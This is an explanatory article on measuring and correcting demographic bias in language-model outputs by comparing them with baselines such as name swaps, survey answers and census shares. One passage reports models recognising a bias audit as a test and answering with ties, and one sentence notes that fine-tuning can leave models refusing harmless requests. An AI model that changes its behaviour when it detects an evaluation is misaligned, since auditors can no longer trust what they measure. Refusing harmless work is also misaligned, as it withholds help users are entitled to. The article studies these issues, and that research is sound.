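# Measuring and correcting bias in deployed language models by matching their outputs to a baseline distribution

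## What it means for a model's outputs to be biased against a baseline

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Employers use them on job applications, care services on case notes, and medical teachers on practice cases. A model is biased when its answers systematically favour or slight some groups of people in those texts, such as women or men, older or younger people, or graduates of a particular university. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so much of this bias lies in how often each answer occurs. Researchers therefore collect many answers, count them, and compare the counts with a reference called the baseline. If someone wants to close the gap, they can use methods that move the answers closer to the baseline while the model is already in use.

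### One answer is one draw

Given a prompt, meaning the text that a user or an application sends, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

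$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, the software always picks the most likely one, so the reply to a given prompt hardly varies, though different prompts still get different replies.

Someone who uses a chatbot normally sees only one of the many responses the model could have given to a prompt. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, repeatedly asked for a short biography of an invented historical figure. Most of the figures were named Elara, but someone who read only one biography would not find the name odd.

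The same effect matters more in medicine. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 1,000 short cases about patients with heart failure (*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, 2025). The patient was a man in 901 of them, while about half of real heart-failure patients in the United States are men. A reviewer who checked the cases one at a time could reasonably approve all 1,000, because the bias appears only when the total number of men is compared with the figure for real patients. The later GPT-4o produced too many men for 11 of the 15 heart and vascular conditions in the study and too many women for the other four, so one can't assume which direction the error will take.

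A patient's gender is easy to count, but text in general has no agreed units. Reif and colleagues interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models and found no common idea of what a "distribution" of texts is. One had noticed that a model's stories about a boy and his pet could have many different plots and still all concern a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, which makes it unclear whether the stories should count as similar.

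The answer depends on what one decides to look at, and so measurement starts with the choice of a feature: the property of the text that someone counts or scores, such as the gender of a character, the sentiment of a comment or the survey option chosen. Write $f(y)$ for the value of the feature in reply $y$, and $x_G$ for a prompt about group $G$. The model's output distribution for that prompt gives each value $v$ the probability

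$$P_G(v) = \sum_{y \,:\, f(y)=v} p(y \mid x_G)$$

Researchers can't sum over all possible replies, so they estimate the distribution by counting over many runs or many questions. The feature can be measured at different levels of the text. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), distinguishes local bias, such as differences in the words likely to follow "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for", from global bias in a whole passage, such as differences in its sentiment. *BiasFreeBench* (2025), a test suite for debiasing methods, scores complete replies because users read those and never see the probabilities behind them.

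### Portrayal and decisions

A distribution can be biased without harming anyone. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) trace the word "bias" to cloth cut on the diagonal and to bowls weighted to roll in a curve. Statisticians later used it for the difference between an expected value and the true one. Research papers often don't address harm. Of the 189 papers on bias in AI systems that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a technical one, so readers have to guess who is harmed and how.

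Researchers usually divide the harms of bias into representational and allocational harms. A representational harm lies in how a text portrays a group. Gallegos and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers "I'm sorry to hear that" when a user mentions being an autistic dad. An allocational harm lies in who gets a job, a loan or a place in a care home.

Biased portrayal can lead to biased allocation. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had several models summarise the care records of 617 older people in London and gender-swapped copies of the same records. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between the genders, but those by Google's Gemma emphasised men's health problems more and understated women's needs more often. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman could receive less care if a social worker reads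 the summary instead of the full file and underestimates her needs. Rickman did not observe any such decision, so this effect on care is a plausible inference.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) simulated a hiring process to measure bias in both salary estimates and short written recommendations. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models for both outputs. Every model's salary estimates were higher on average for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, although the difference could go either way on a single résumé. The recommendations for the female versions used more words conveying warmth and fewer conveying assertiveness.

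The male and female versions differed in wording as well as name, with adjectives such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. Keita and colleagues separated the effects of gender and wording in a further experiment on 300 résumés. With the adjectives and similar phrases held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models when the prompt cast the model as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it cast the model as a senior expert. The pay gap is therefore partly a response to gender itself, while the difference in how the recommendations portrayed men and women came almost entirely from the planted wording. An auditor who examined only one of these outputs would have reached a different conclusion about the models.

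### Two universities

A simpler case will serve from here on. An employer has an assistant, built on a language model, that writes a one-line comment on each job candidate. A classifier, which is a second program that sorts text into categories, scores every comment as negative, neutral or positive. After many comments on candidates from two universities, A and B, the output distributions look like this:

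| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| University B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The numbers are invented. The set-up is similar to an experiment in *MPF* (2025), in which Guan, Lin and colleagues wrote questions about a fictional "X-University", replaced that name with the names of 30 real universities, and scored the sentiment of a model's answers.

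Graduates of B get negative comments four times as often as graduates of A, but the pattern is easy to miss. If one comment is drawn at random for each university, A's comment scores higher in 54 percent of pairs, the two score the same in 34.5 percent, and B's scores higher in 11.5 percent. A hiring manager who reads a few comments at a time will sometimes see a more favorable comment about a B graduate than about an A graduate, and may conclude that there is no bias.

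Gaps of this kind exist in real models, though the measured ones are much smaller. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, gave four models identical candidates and changed only the name and the university. On a ten-point scale, candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology scored about 0.3 points higher than candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, while the ethnic origin of the name made no statistically detectable difference. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, had found a similar contrast across twelve models. The effects of gender and race had faded from most of the newer ones, while the effects of the college were more persistent. The models in both experiments are now old or small, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

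### Biased compared with what?

The table shows that the two distributions differ, but not whether the assistant is biased against university B. The distributions would also differ if B's candidates had weaker résumés and the comments reflected that. To call the difference a bias, we have to say what the shares should be compared with. A baseline is any distribution used for that comparison, whether it comes from swapping the names, from people's answers or from population statistics.

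Suppose the employer reruns the assistant on the same résumés, changing only the university's name, and gets the same table. Then the name alone makes the difference, and against a baseline of equal treatment, the share of positive comments is 40 percentage points lower for B than for A. Now suppose experienced recruiters commented on the same candidates and wrote positive comments on only 20 percent of those from B. Measured against the recruiters, the assistant is 10 points too favorable to B. The direction of the measured bias therefore depends on the baseline. The recruiters' figure doesn't prove that the lower share is right, since they may share a prejudice against B.

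Gallegos and colleagues state the two ideas formally. Invariance requires a model's outputs to be identical, under some chosen measure, when one group's name replaces another's in the prompt. Replicated distributions requires each neutral word $w$ to be as frequent in text about group $G$ as it is in a reference dataset $D$:

$$P_{\hat{Y}}(w \mid G) = P_D(w \mid G)$$

If the reference dataset treats two groups differently, a model that reproduces it must do the same, so no model can both match the dataset and satisfy invariance on the same words. Invariance also constrains only the difference between groups, not the level. The employer could satisfy it with 70 percent positive comments for everyone, or with 30 percent. Gallegos and colleagues conclude that there is no universal specification of fairness.

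Some tests have an implicit baseline. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) uses StereoSet, a dataset that pairs a stereotyped continuation of a sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal score is 50, a baseline someone chose, which means that the model prefers the stereotype in exactly half of the examples.

A baseline becomes a target when someone decides that the outputs ought to match it. That decision is a value judgement, and the same technical methods can remove a bias or introduce one, depending on the baseline chosen. Guan and colleagues moved one model's answers towards a baseline that treated all universities alike, and then towards simulated answers from human-resources staff, which favoured the top universities. The model's answers came close to the target each time.

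### Correcting a model that is already in use

Most people who encounter a biased model cannot train a better one on more balanced text, though that would seem the thorough remedy. A company that rents a model through an API, a connection that passes text back and forth, cannot change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Where the weights are public, the obstacle is the computing power and time required. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, notes that training on human ratings typically takes several graphics processors and days of work even for a small model with seven billion weights, and that it can leave the model refusing harmless requests.

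Another reason, which more money would not remove, is that the same distribution can suit one use and be a problem in another. A set of cases in which nine in ten patients are men would suit a casebook for doctors in a men's prison, but it misleads students of cardiology. The British government's guidance *LLM Bias* therefore grades risk by application, and rates a chatbot for millions of patients as far riskier than a coding assistant for one small team. The developer of a general model cannot foresee every use, whereas the employer with the two universities knows exactly what the comments are for.

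Post-deployment debiasing is the attempt to reduce bias in a finished model that is already in use. It can act at six points:

- An instruction or a few examples in the prompt can ask for even treatment, which costs almost nothing, though *C2PO* (2025) warns that success depends heavily on the wording.
- Through sampling, an application can draw several replies, perhaps under different instructions, and select or mix them so that the whole collection has the right proportions.
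- Software can raise or lower token probabilities just before the draw, as *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) does without any retraining.
- Inside the model, one can alter the activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the next token; Chand and colleagues look for a direction in them that separates "he is" from "she is", and subtract it.
- A filter or a second program can block, rewrite or re-score the finished text before anyone acts on it.
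- Light further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the weights themselves with a small set of examples or rewards.

Someone who can only send text to a model and receive text back can work only with the prompt, the sampling and the finished reply. Raheem's most effective method works within that limit. A second model scores a proposed word for fairness and fluency and explains what is wrong with it, and then the first model tries again. The baseline is whatever the second model rates as fair, which is convenient but hard to inspect.

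The employer first sets the baseline, because every later number depends on it. Next, the employer estimates the assistant's output distribution from enough comments that chance does not dominate the shares, and measures the gap between the two distributions, for example with KL divergence. Steering the assistant at one of the six points makes sense only after this. Finally, the employer tests the corrected assistant on new candidates and checks for bias beyond the two universities. Chand and colleagues tried four debiasing methods on ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias frequently made another kind worse or the text less coherent. A correction that lifts the comments on B's graduates might make those on religious candidates harsher, and the employer could not detect this from the shares for A and B.

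## Choosing the baseline: swapped groups, human answers or population statistics

The employer with the two universities can compare the assistant's comments with those it writes when the name is swapped, or with recruiters' comments. Texts that invent people instead of judging them, such as stories and practice cases, are commonly compared with official statistics on who lives in a country or works in a profession. These baselines require different data and often give different results for the same outputs. Whichever baseline is used, people must still decide whether the outputs should match it.

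### Changing only the group

A counterfactual baseline comes from the model itself. An auditor runs pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name, and any departure from invariance counts as bias. For groups $A$ and $B$, invariance of the output distribution means

$$P_A(v) = P_B(v) \quad \text{for every value } v$$

The auditor needs no survey or census, only prompts and access to the model.

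Economists first used the method on people. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically White names drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

The related term "counterfactual fairness" has a stricter meaning. Matt Kusner and colleagues defined it in 2017 for decisions about real people:

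$$P(\hat d_{A \leftarrow a} = c \mid X = x) = P(\hat d_{A \leftarrow a'} = c \mid X = x)$$

Here $\hat d$ is the decision, $X$ is what the decision-maker knows about the person, and $A \leftarrow a$ means setting the person's group to $a$ in a causal model of their life. Anything group membership would have affected, such as schooling, changes too. A name swap leaves the schooling on the résumé unchanged, which makes it far easier to carry out because nobody has to model how the person's life would have gone. But it can't detect a penalty for something like a career break, which is more common among women, because both versions of the résumé contain it.

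### SAGED: automating the swap

Writing matched prompts by hand is slow, and a model may have seen well-known test questions during training. In *SAGED* (2024), Guan, Wang and colleagues automated the work with a five-stage pipeline: scraping, assembling, generating, extracting and diagnosing.

Scraping collects sentences about the things being compared, by default from Wikipedia. Assembling turns each sentence into a prompt, either by cutting it near the main verb for the model to finish or by having a language model write a question about it. At this point, software makes the swap, called branching, by replacing the subject of each original question with every other subject, so that a question about one company's shares becomes the same question about Tesla and about Apple. In the generating stage the models answer, and in the extracting stage classifiers turn each answer into numbers,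 such as a sentiment score. Diagnosing then summarises the scores for each group and compares the summaries.

One of the comparisons is the impact ratio. The selection rate of a group, $SR_G$, is the share of its scores that reach some threshold, by default the average over all groups, and the ratio divides the lowest rate by the highest:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\min_G SR_G}{\max_G SR_G}$$

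If a positive comment counts as selection, the two universities have an impact ratio of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American hiring guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats that threshold in its entry on SAGED. The threshold is a rule of thumb and doesn't account for how many answers each rate is based on.

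The scores themselves can be off. A classifier may rate a sentence lower merely because the word "Russia" is in it, and a gloomy question tends to draw a gloomy answer about any country. Guan and colleagues therefore also score the source text behind each prompt, and subtract:

$$f_{\text{calibrated}}(x) = f(x) - f(\text{baseline})$$

Suppose a source sentence scores 0.48 when it is about Russia and 0.50 when it is about Italy, and the model's answers score 0.40 and 0.55, a gap of 0.15. Subtracting the source scores leaves −0.08 and 0.05, a gap of 0.13. This works as intended when the source texts differ only in the country, because the 0.02 removed then comes from the classifier. If the source texts are the real Wikipedia articles, the subtraction also removes any difference in how Wikipedia describes the two countries, so the baseline is Wikipedia's treatment of them, which may be unequal.

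Guan and colleagues avoided that problem in their demonstration by starting from a fictional country, "IdeaCoun". GPT-4o wrote articles about it, the pipeline made 75 questions from the articles, and branching those questions to the G20 members gave 1,575. Four small models answered them. The table gives the lowest impact ratio between countries and the largest Z-score, which is how many standard deviations the most unusual country is from the average.

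| | Impact ratio | Impact ratio, calibrated | Largest Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text alone | 0.92 | – | 3.16 |
| Gemma2 (9b) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 (8b) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Mistral (7b) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2 (7b) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 2.19 |

The row for the source text shows the classifier's own bias, since those sentences differ only in the country. This bias is small, but subtracting it moves Mistral from just above the four-fifths threshold to just below it. Gemma2 and Llama 3.1 have the widest gaps, which are spread over many countries, while the smaller gaps of Mistral and Qwen2 come more from a few outliers. Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the lowest-scoring countries for all four models, and only Qwen2 wrote about China more positively than average. Instructions also affected the results. When told to play Joe Biden, Llama 3.1 had selection rates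 of 0.33 for China, 0.24 for Russia and 0.23 for Saudi Arabia, against an average of 0.57.

These are 2024 models, compressed to run on modest hardware, so the numbers are out of date. A more lasting problem is that an accurate answer to a question about press freedom or the courts may be more negative for Russia than for Canada. Guan and colleagues accept the general point that a model which describes bad pears as worse than good apples is not necessarily biased against pears. A baseline of equal sentiment for every country can't separate accurate differences from prejudiced ones. Swapping groups is easier to justify when the group should not affect the answer, as with a name on a job application.

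### Equal, but at what level?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports such a test on fourteen models. Each model was given a real entry-level job posting and a candidate profile, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The profiles came in 24,024 pairs that were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results would not remain significant after a correction for testing so many models.

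OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable racial gap, at 0.16 and 0.14 points, but GPT-oss-120b called back 13 percent of candidates and GPT-5.4-mini called back 78 percent. Anyone who wants to correct a model towards equal treatment therefore has to take the target callback rate from another source.

Comparing swapped groups doesn't show whether the overall level of treatment is right, which in medicine can matter more than the gap between groups. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had models decide on pain treatment for patients who differed only in race and sex. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Yet the reference patient, a White man, received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses,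 depending on the configuration. A model near the bottom of that range may undertreat pain equally in every group. The result on opioids is also less certain than the one on pain ratings. In a smaller first study with four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Equal shares can also hide unequal answers. GPT-oss-120b called back only the White candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black candidate in 1,421. These numbers nearly cancel, so the gap is close to zero, but they are large for a model that accepts so few candidates. In more than 40% of the pairs where it accepted the White candidate, it rejected the otherwise identical Black candidate. A rejected candidate who saw the other file might find a problem that comparing only the distributions would miss.

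Some of those split decisions probably have nothing to do with race. Models can change their answers even when the prompt stays the same and the temperature is zero. Young and Matthews cite measurements of clinical agents built on six models. Depending on the model, the agents chose a different action in 2.5 to 23.7 percent of identical reruns. If ten percent of answers change after a name swap, the usual instability may account for all of the changes. An auditor therefore also needs to rerun the unchanged prompt and compare the answers.

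### What a name stands for

The test also depends on how the prompt conveys the group. A name may suggest class, age or foreignness along with race, and one name may have associations that others from the same group lack. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds that a model may link a surname with an elite university and still not favour that surname in a later decision, so an auditor has to test the decision itself. Young and Matthews report an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers. Even the direction of the measured bias could depend on the cue.

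*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) also varied the form of the question. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients by rating them, answering yes or no, or ranking four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the rankings, being listed first improved a person's result by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, though the data are insufficient to conclude that the position effect is larger.

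The models always ranked four applications as tied when they differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89 percent of the time. It's unclear whether they gave ties because they recognised the test or because the text was otherwise identical, but an auditor learns little from a ranking of obvious copies. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only when they hid the comparison among applications of differing quality, which they balanced across groups.

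That balance is easy to lose. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower under a reworded prompt, but the Black and White names had ended up on different applications. When the researchers compared similar applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

### The answers of real people

A swapped name is no help with a question such as whether abortion should be legal. The prompt concerns no particular group, and there is no answer that a model ought to give to everyone. One can compare the model's answers with those of the public instead. For a survey question with answer options $v$, the human baseline for group $G$ is the weighted share of its members who chose each option:

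$$H_G(v) = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} w_i \, \mathbf{1}[y_i = v]}{\sum_{i \in G} w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer of respondent $i$, and the weight $w_i$ corrects for some kinds of people being more likely to answer surveys than others. Under this baseline, bias is the distance between the model's distribution and $H_G$, so an equal split between the options is unbiased only if $H_G$ is also an equal split.

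Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA, the best-known dataset of this kind. Its questions come from American public opinion polls on topics from abortion to automation, and the poll data provide a separate baseline for each of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' answers about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people.

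Later in 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. It takes its questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and groups respondents by country. The model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to answer like people from a given country moved its answers closer to theirs, though the answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the question into another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

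Both sets of findings are about models from 2022 and 2023, so models in use today may not share the leftward or American lean. The datasets also cover only multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice among four options may not predict what it writes when a user asks for advice.

Human decisions can also serve as the baseline, and results from Gao and colleagues allow this comparison for newer models. Their test copies a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found that White names received 1.6 percentage points more callbacks. Of the fourteen models, GPT-3.5-turbo comes closest to that gap, at 2.12 points. With human employers as the baseline, it would therefore count as the least biased model, although it was the only one that discriminated against Black applicants. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost no gap, would count as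 more biased.

Comparing overall callback rates gives yet another ranking. GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91 percent of candidates, whereas employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment called back about 6.5 percent of those with Black names and 9.7 percent of those with White names. Anyone using a human baseline therefore has to specify which aspect of people's behaviour the model should match. A useful aspect, such as employers' selectivity, may come with one that nobody wants to copy, such as the racial gap in callbacks.

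Medical records have the same problem. Young and Matthews review research in which 45 percent of women at one emergency department received an opioid, compared with 56 percent of men with similar levels of pain. A model that matched those records would reproduce the difference. Human baselines are most defensible when the goal is to learn what people think, as in an opinion poll, and least defensible when people were trying to get something right and some of them failed. Even with a poll, the baseline depends on whose views the sample represents.

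Human answers are also expensive. The employer would have to pay recruiters to comment on enough candidates from both universities, and repeat this as jobs and candidates change. A model can simulate the recruiters for almost nothing, but then the baseline is also a model's output.

### Counting workers, residents or categories

When a model invents people, the auditor measures the share who belong to each group and looks for baseline shares to compare with. A single answer doesn't affect how anyone is treated, and no survey respondent has answered the same question.

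Workforce statistics are one source for the baseline. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, took the shares of men and women in 225 professions from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, such as 92 percent women for dental assistants. They measured how strongly models associate each profession with each gender, and compared the results with both these shares and an even split. The text-generating models they tested, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, showed no bias relative to the even split, but the same outputs showed notable bias relative to the workforce shares.

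The baseline can also come from census figures for the whole population, which cover attributes such as religion that labour statistics may lack. A baseline that gives each group an equal share requires only a list of groups and no data on people. If the list has three religions, each gets a third.

Statistics can be missing or out of date, and some developers use a language model to supply them. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, did this for image generation by having GPT-4o list the demographic groups for an occupation, along with their proportions, its sources and its level of confidence. If confidence is low, the system uses equal shares across a scale of skin tones instead. They log the replies so that an auditor can check them, because a model may have the proportions wrong. Depending on the quality of the data, the baseline can be actual shares for one occupation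 and equal shares for another, and a user who compares the two might not notice.

### From a baseline to a target

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77 and 100 percent of the characters were women, depending on the model. The statistics disagree about how far off that is:

| Baseline | Share of women | Excess at 77 percent | Excess at 100 percent |
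|---|---|---|---|
| Current US chief executives | 33.0 percent | 44.0 points | 67.0 points |
| US residents | 49.8 percent | 27.2 points | 50.2 points |
| Equal categories | 50.0 percent | 27.0 points | 50.0 points |

One could also hold that no particular share is right, in which case there is no excess. The table can't be used to settle this, because it shows what a population is like and not what the outputs should look like. Zheng and colleagues argue that using a population statistic as a target takes four separate commitments, each of which needs a defence.

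An auditor must first state what is being evaluated, for what use, and what counts as one observation. Here the auditor is evaluating invented characters in ordinary present-day fiction, and each text's main character is one observation. An invented character has no true gender, so only the pattern across many texts can be criticized, not any single character.

The next step is to choose whose representation matters. Zheng and colleagues choose the residents of the country named in the prompt. They assume that a story set in the United States represents its public, and that leaving out part of that public needs a justification. They reject current chief executives as the baseline for such stories, but would accept them for a simulation of the workforce or a historical reconstruction.

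The auditor must then decide how to divide the representation among those people. If every resident has the same weight $w$, and $C_a$ is the set of residents in category $a$, the weight of the category is $w|C_a|$, and its target share is

$$P^*(a) = \frac{w\,|C_a|}{\sum_b w\,|C_b|} = \frac{|C_a|}{\sum_b |C_b|}$$

which is simply its share of the population. The job has dropped out of the formula, so the target for nurses, engineers and chief executives is the same.

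The remaining step is to find a census or survey, a list of categories, and a rule for matching the words in a story to those categories. This step can fail even when the rest is sound. Zheng and colleagues studied twelve countries and regions, and found usable sources on religion for eleven, on sexual orientation for six, and on race or ethnicity for only five. They gave no score where the data were missing.

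At the end of this there is a target, and one can compute a distance from it. To call the distance unfair takes two more premises. One is that unfairness in this setting just is distance from the best-justified target, which someone might deny, for example by caring only that no group disappears altogether. The other is that the measured distance is close to the one that matters:

$$d(\hat q, P^*_{\text{geo}}) \approx d(q, P^\dagger)$$

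The left side contains the shares observed in a finite number of texts, $\hat q$, and the target from population data, $P^*_{\text{geo}}$. The right side contains the shares the model would produce in the long run, $q$, and the target that would survive a complete examination of the alternatives, $P^\dagger$. More texts bring $\hat q$ closer to $q$, and better statistics would improve the measurement of the public, but no amount of data can show that the right target is among those considered. Zheng and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, so they report distances from a target they have defended, without concluding whether the model is fair.

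### AP-Bench

They applied the scheme in a test called AP-Bench. Six models wrote stories and character sketches about people in six jobs and twelve places, 51,840 texts in all. Half of the prompts did not ask for demographic details. The other half required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but let it choose each one. The main results come from the second half, because the models rarely mentioned race, religion or orientation unless asked.

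The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the population shares, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Averaged over race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, the score ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. Chance can't explain scores that high, because simulated models that matched the population exactly scored at most about 0.033 with the same number of texts.

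Sexual orientation contributed most, with divergences from 0.776 to 0.933. Because 94 to 98 percent of people in the population data are heterosexual, a divergence near 0.933 is possible only if hardly any of the characters were heterosexual. The prompt may have contributed to this as much as the models did. An instruction to state a character's orientation could suggest that it is worth stating, and in a separate experiment the answers shifted when the prompt asked for one attribute at a time.

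Zheng and colleagues then kept every text but changed the baseline from population shares to equal shares for each category. The average score fell modestly for all six models, from 0.561 to 0.493 for GPT-5.6. Scores for individual combinations of attribute, place, job and type of text changed much more, by 0.279 to 0.355 on average depending on the model, but some rose while others fell, so the changes partly cancelled out. Auditors often choose a baseline without comment, but if a developer had set a maximum acceptable distance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, changing the baseline would have switched 12.8 to 40 percent of the combinations between passing and failing.

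### Residents or the workforce?

The argument against workforce shares is that they record who got the job. Schooling, hiring practices, promotion and discrimination all contributed to the 33 percent of chief executives who are women, and the figure can't show which of these were fair. Writers don't have to match the workforce when they invent a chief executive. If characters must match it, past exclusion limits who can appear even in fiction. That choice needs a justification beyond the accuracy of the statistics.

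Shrestha and Srinivasan argue the opposite, that a model that departs from real distributions is likely to mislead people, much as it does when it invents facts. They note that computer scientists often call a result biased when psychologists would consider it an accurate picture of reality. An even split would be a mistake in health care, where some conditions are more common in one sex or age group.

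Their argument is strong when readers use the text to learn about the world. Medical students do this with heart-failure cases, so the sensible comparison there is with actual heart-failure patients, not all residents. The argument is weaker for a short story, because making one invented executive a woman doesn't misreport any fact about the labour market. Still, someone who read hundreds of such stories might conclude that women now run half of all companies. Zheng and colleagues set that worry aside without refuting it, by specifying a use whose purpose isn't to inform readers about the workforce. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the text is for, which a general-purpose chatbot can't determine from a one-line request.

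The population baseline also has weaknesses. It includes children and pensioners, who could not be chief executives today. Zheng and colleagues concede that borders and migration, which shape the population, also have a history, and that other publics, such as the intended readers, might be a better baseline. People qualified for the job would be a natural compromise, but that choice would need a separate defence and data that are hard to find.

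The choice of baseline matters more for some jobs than for others. Zheng and colleagues compared the gender of characters in the same American stories with both the workforce and the population. Averaged over six jobs, all six models were slightly further from the workforce than from the population, by 0.030 to 0.061. For a single job, the two scores differed by about 0.15 on average, with some jobs closer to the workforce and others closer to the population. A model that makes every nurse and every engineer a woman scores much better on nurses and much worse on engineers when the baseline is the workforce instead of the population.

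### The case for equal categories

Giving every category an equal share keeps small groups from vanishing. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are 0.19 percent of the American population in the census data that AP-Bench uses, so a model that matched the population would write about them in roughly one of every 500 stories, and most users would never see such a story.

If every category gets an equal share, the shares depend on how the categories are drawn up. The American data have eight categories of race and ethnicity, so each would get 12.5 percent of the characters. One Pacific Islander would then count for as much as about 300 non-Hispanic White residents. Splitting the Asian category into Chinese, Indian and other Asian Americans would raise the share of Asian characters from 12.5 to 30 percent without any change in the population. Weighting every person equally avoids this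 problem, because the parts of a divided category still add up to the same total.

The choice between population shares and equal shares hardly matters for gender, since 49.8 and 50 percent are almost the same target, but it does matter for race, religion and sexual orientation, where groups differ greatly in size. Equal shares suit purposes that require coverage, such as testing a product on every kind of user. Anyone who uses them as a standard of fair representation needs to justify the list of categories as well as the equal weighting.

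Someone who wants more visibility for a marginalised group can instead start from the population and raise that group's weight. Zheng and colleagues write such a corrective target as

$$P_{\text{corr}}(a) = \frac{\omega_a P_{\text{pop}}(a)}{\sum_b \omega_b P_{\text{pop}}(b)}$$

If a group makes up 10 percent of the population and has a weight of 3 while everyone else has a weight of 1, its share rises to 25 percent and every other group's share falls by a sixth. Anyone using the formula has to specify which groups gain, by how much, and at whose expense. A goal of "more diversity" specifies none of this, and a small group is not necessarily disadvantaged.

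### A baseline for the two universities

The employer's candidates are real people, so the reasoning about invented characters doesn't apply. Population shares don't show how many of B's graduates deserve a positive comment. Swapping the university's name works better if the employer believes the name alone should make no difference, but it doesn't determine how often comments should be positive.

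Recruiters could supply a baseline by commenting on the same résumés with the university's name removed. Their shares of negative, neutral and positive comments would show how strict the assistant should be. The employer could then require the assistant's comments to have the same distribution whichever university is named, and that distribution to be close to the recruiters' overall. Other clues, such as the town or a student society, might still reveal the university, and the recruiters may have prejudices about those too. The employer would have to remove such clues as well, or accept that the baseline is only partly blind.

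## Estimating what the model says

Once the employer has chosen a baseline, an auditor needs to estimate the assistant's own output distribution to compare with it. The auditor can read the token probabilities of the possible answers, run the same prompt many times, request a long list of answers in one reply, or ask the model to write down percentages. These methods can give very different distributions for the same model and question. Some measure how the model answers, while others measure its prediction of how a group of people would answer.

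### Token probabilities

Take a survey question with options A to D and a prompt that asks for a single letter. The auditor looks up the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply and rescales the four numbers so that they add up to 1. If $T_v$ is the set of tokens that count as option $v$, such as "A" and "a", the estimate is

$$\hat P(v) = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_v} p(t \mid x)}{\sum_{u} \sum_{t \in T_u} p(t \mid x)}$$

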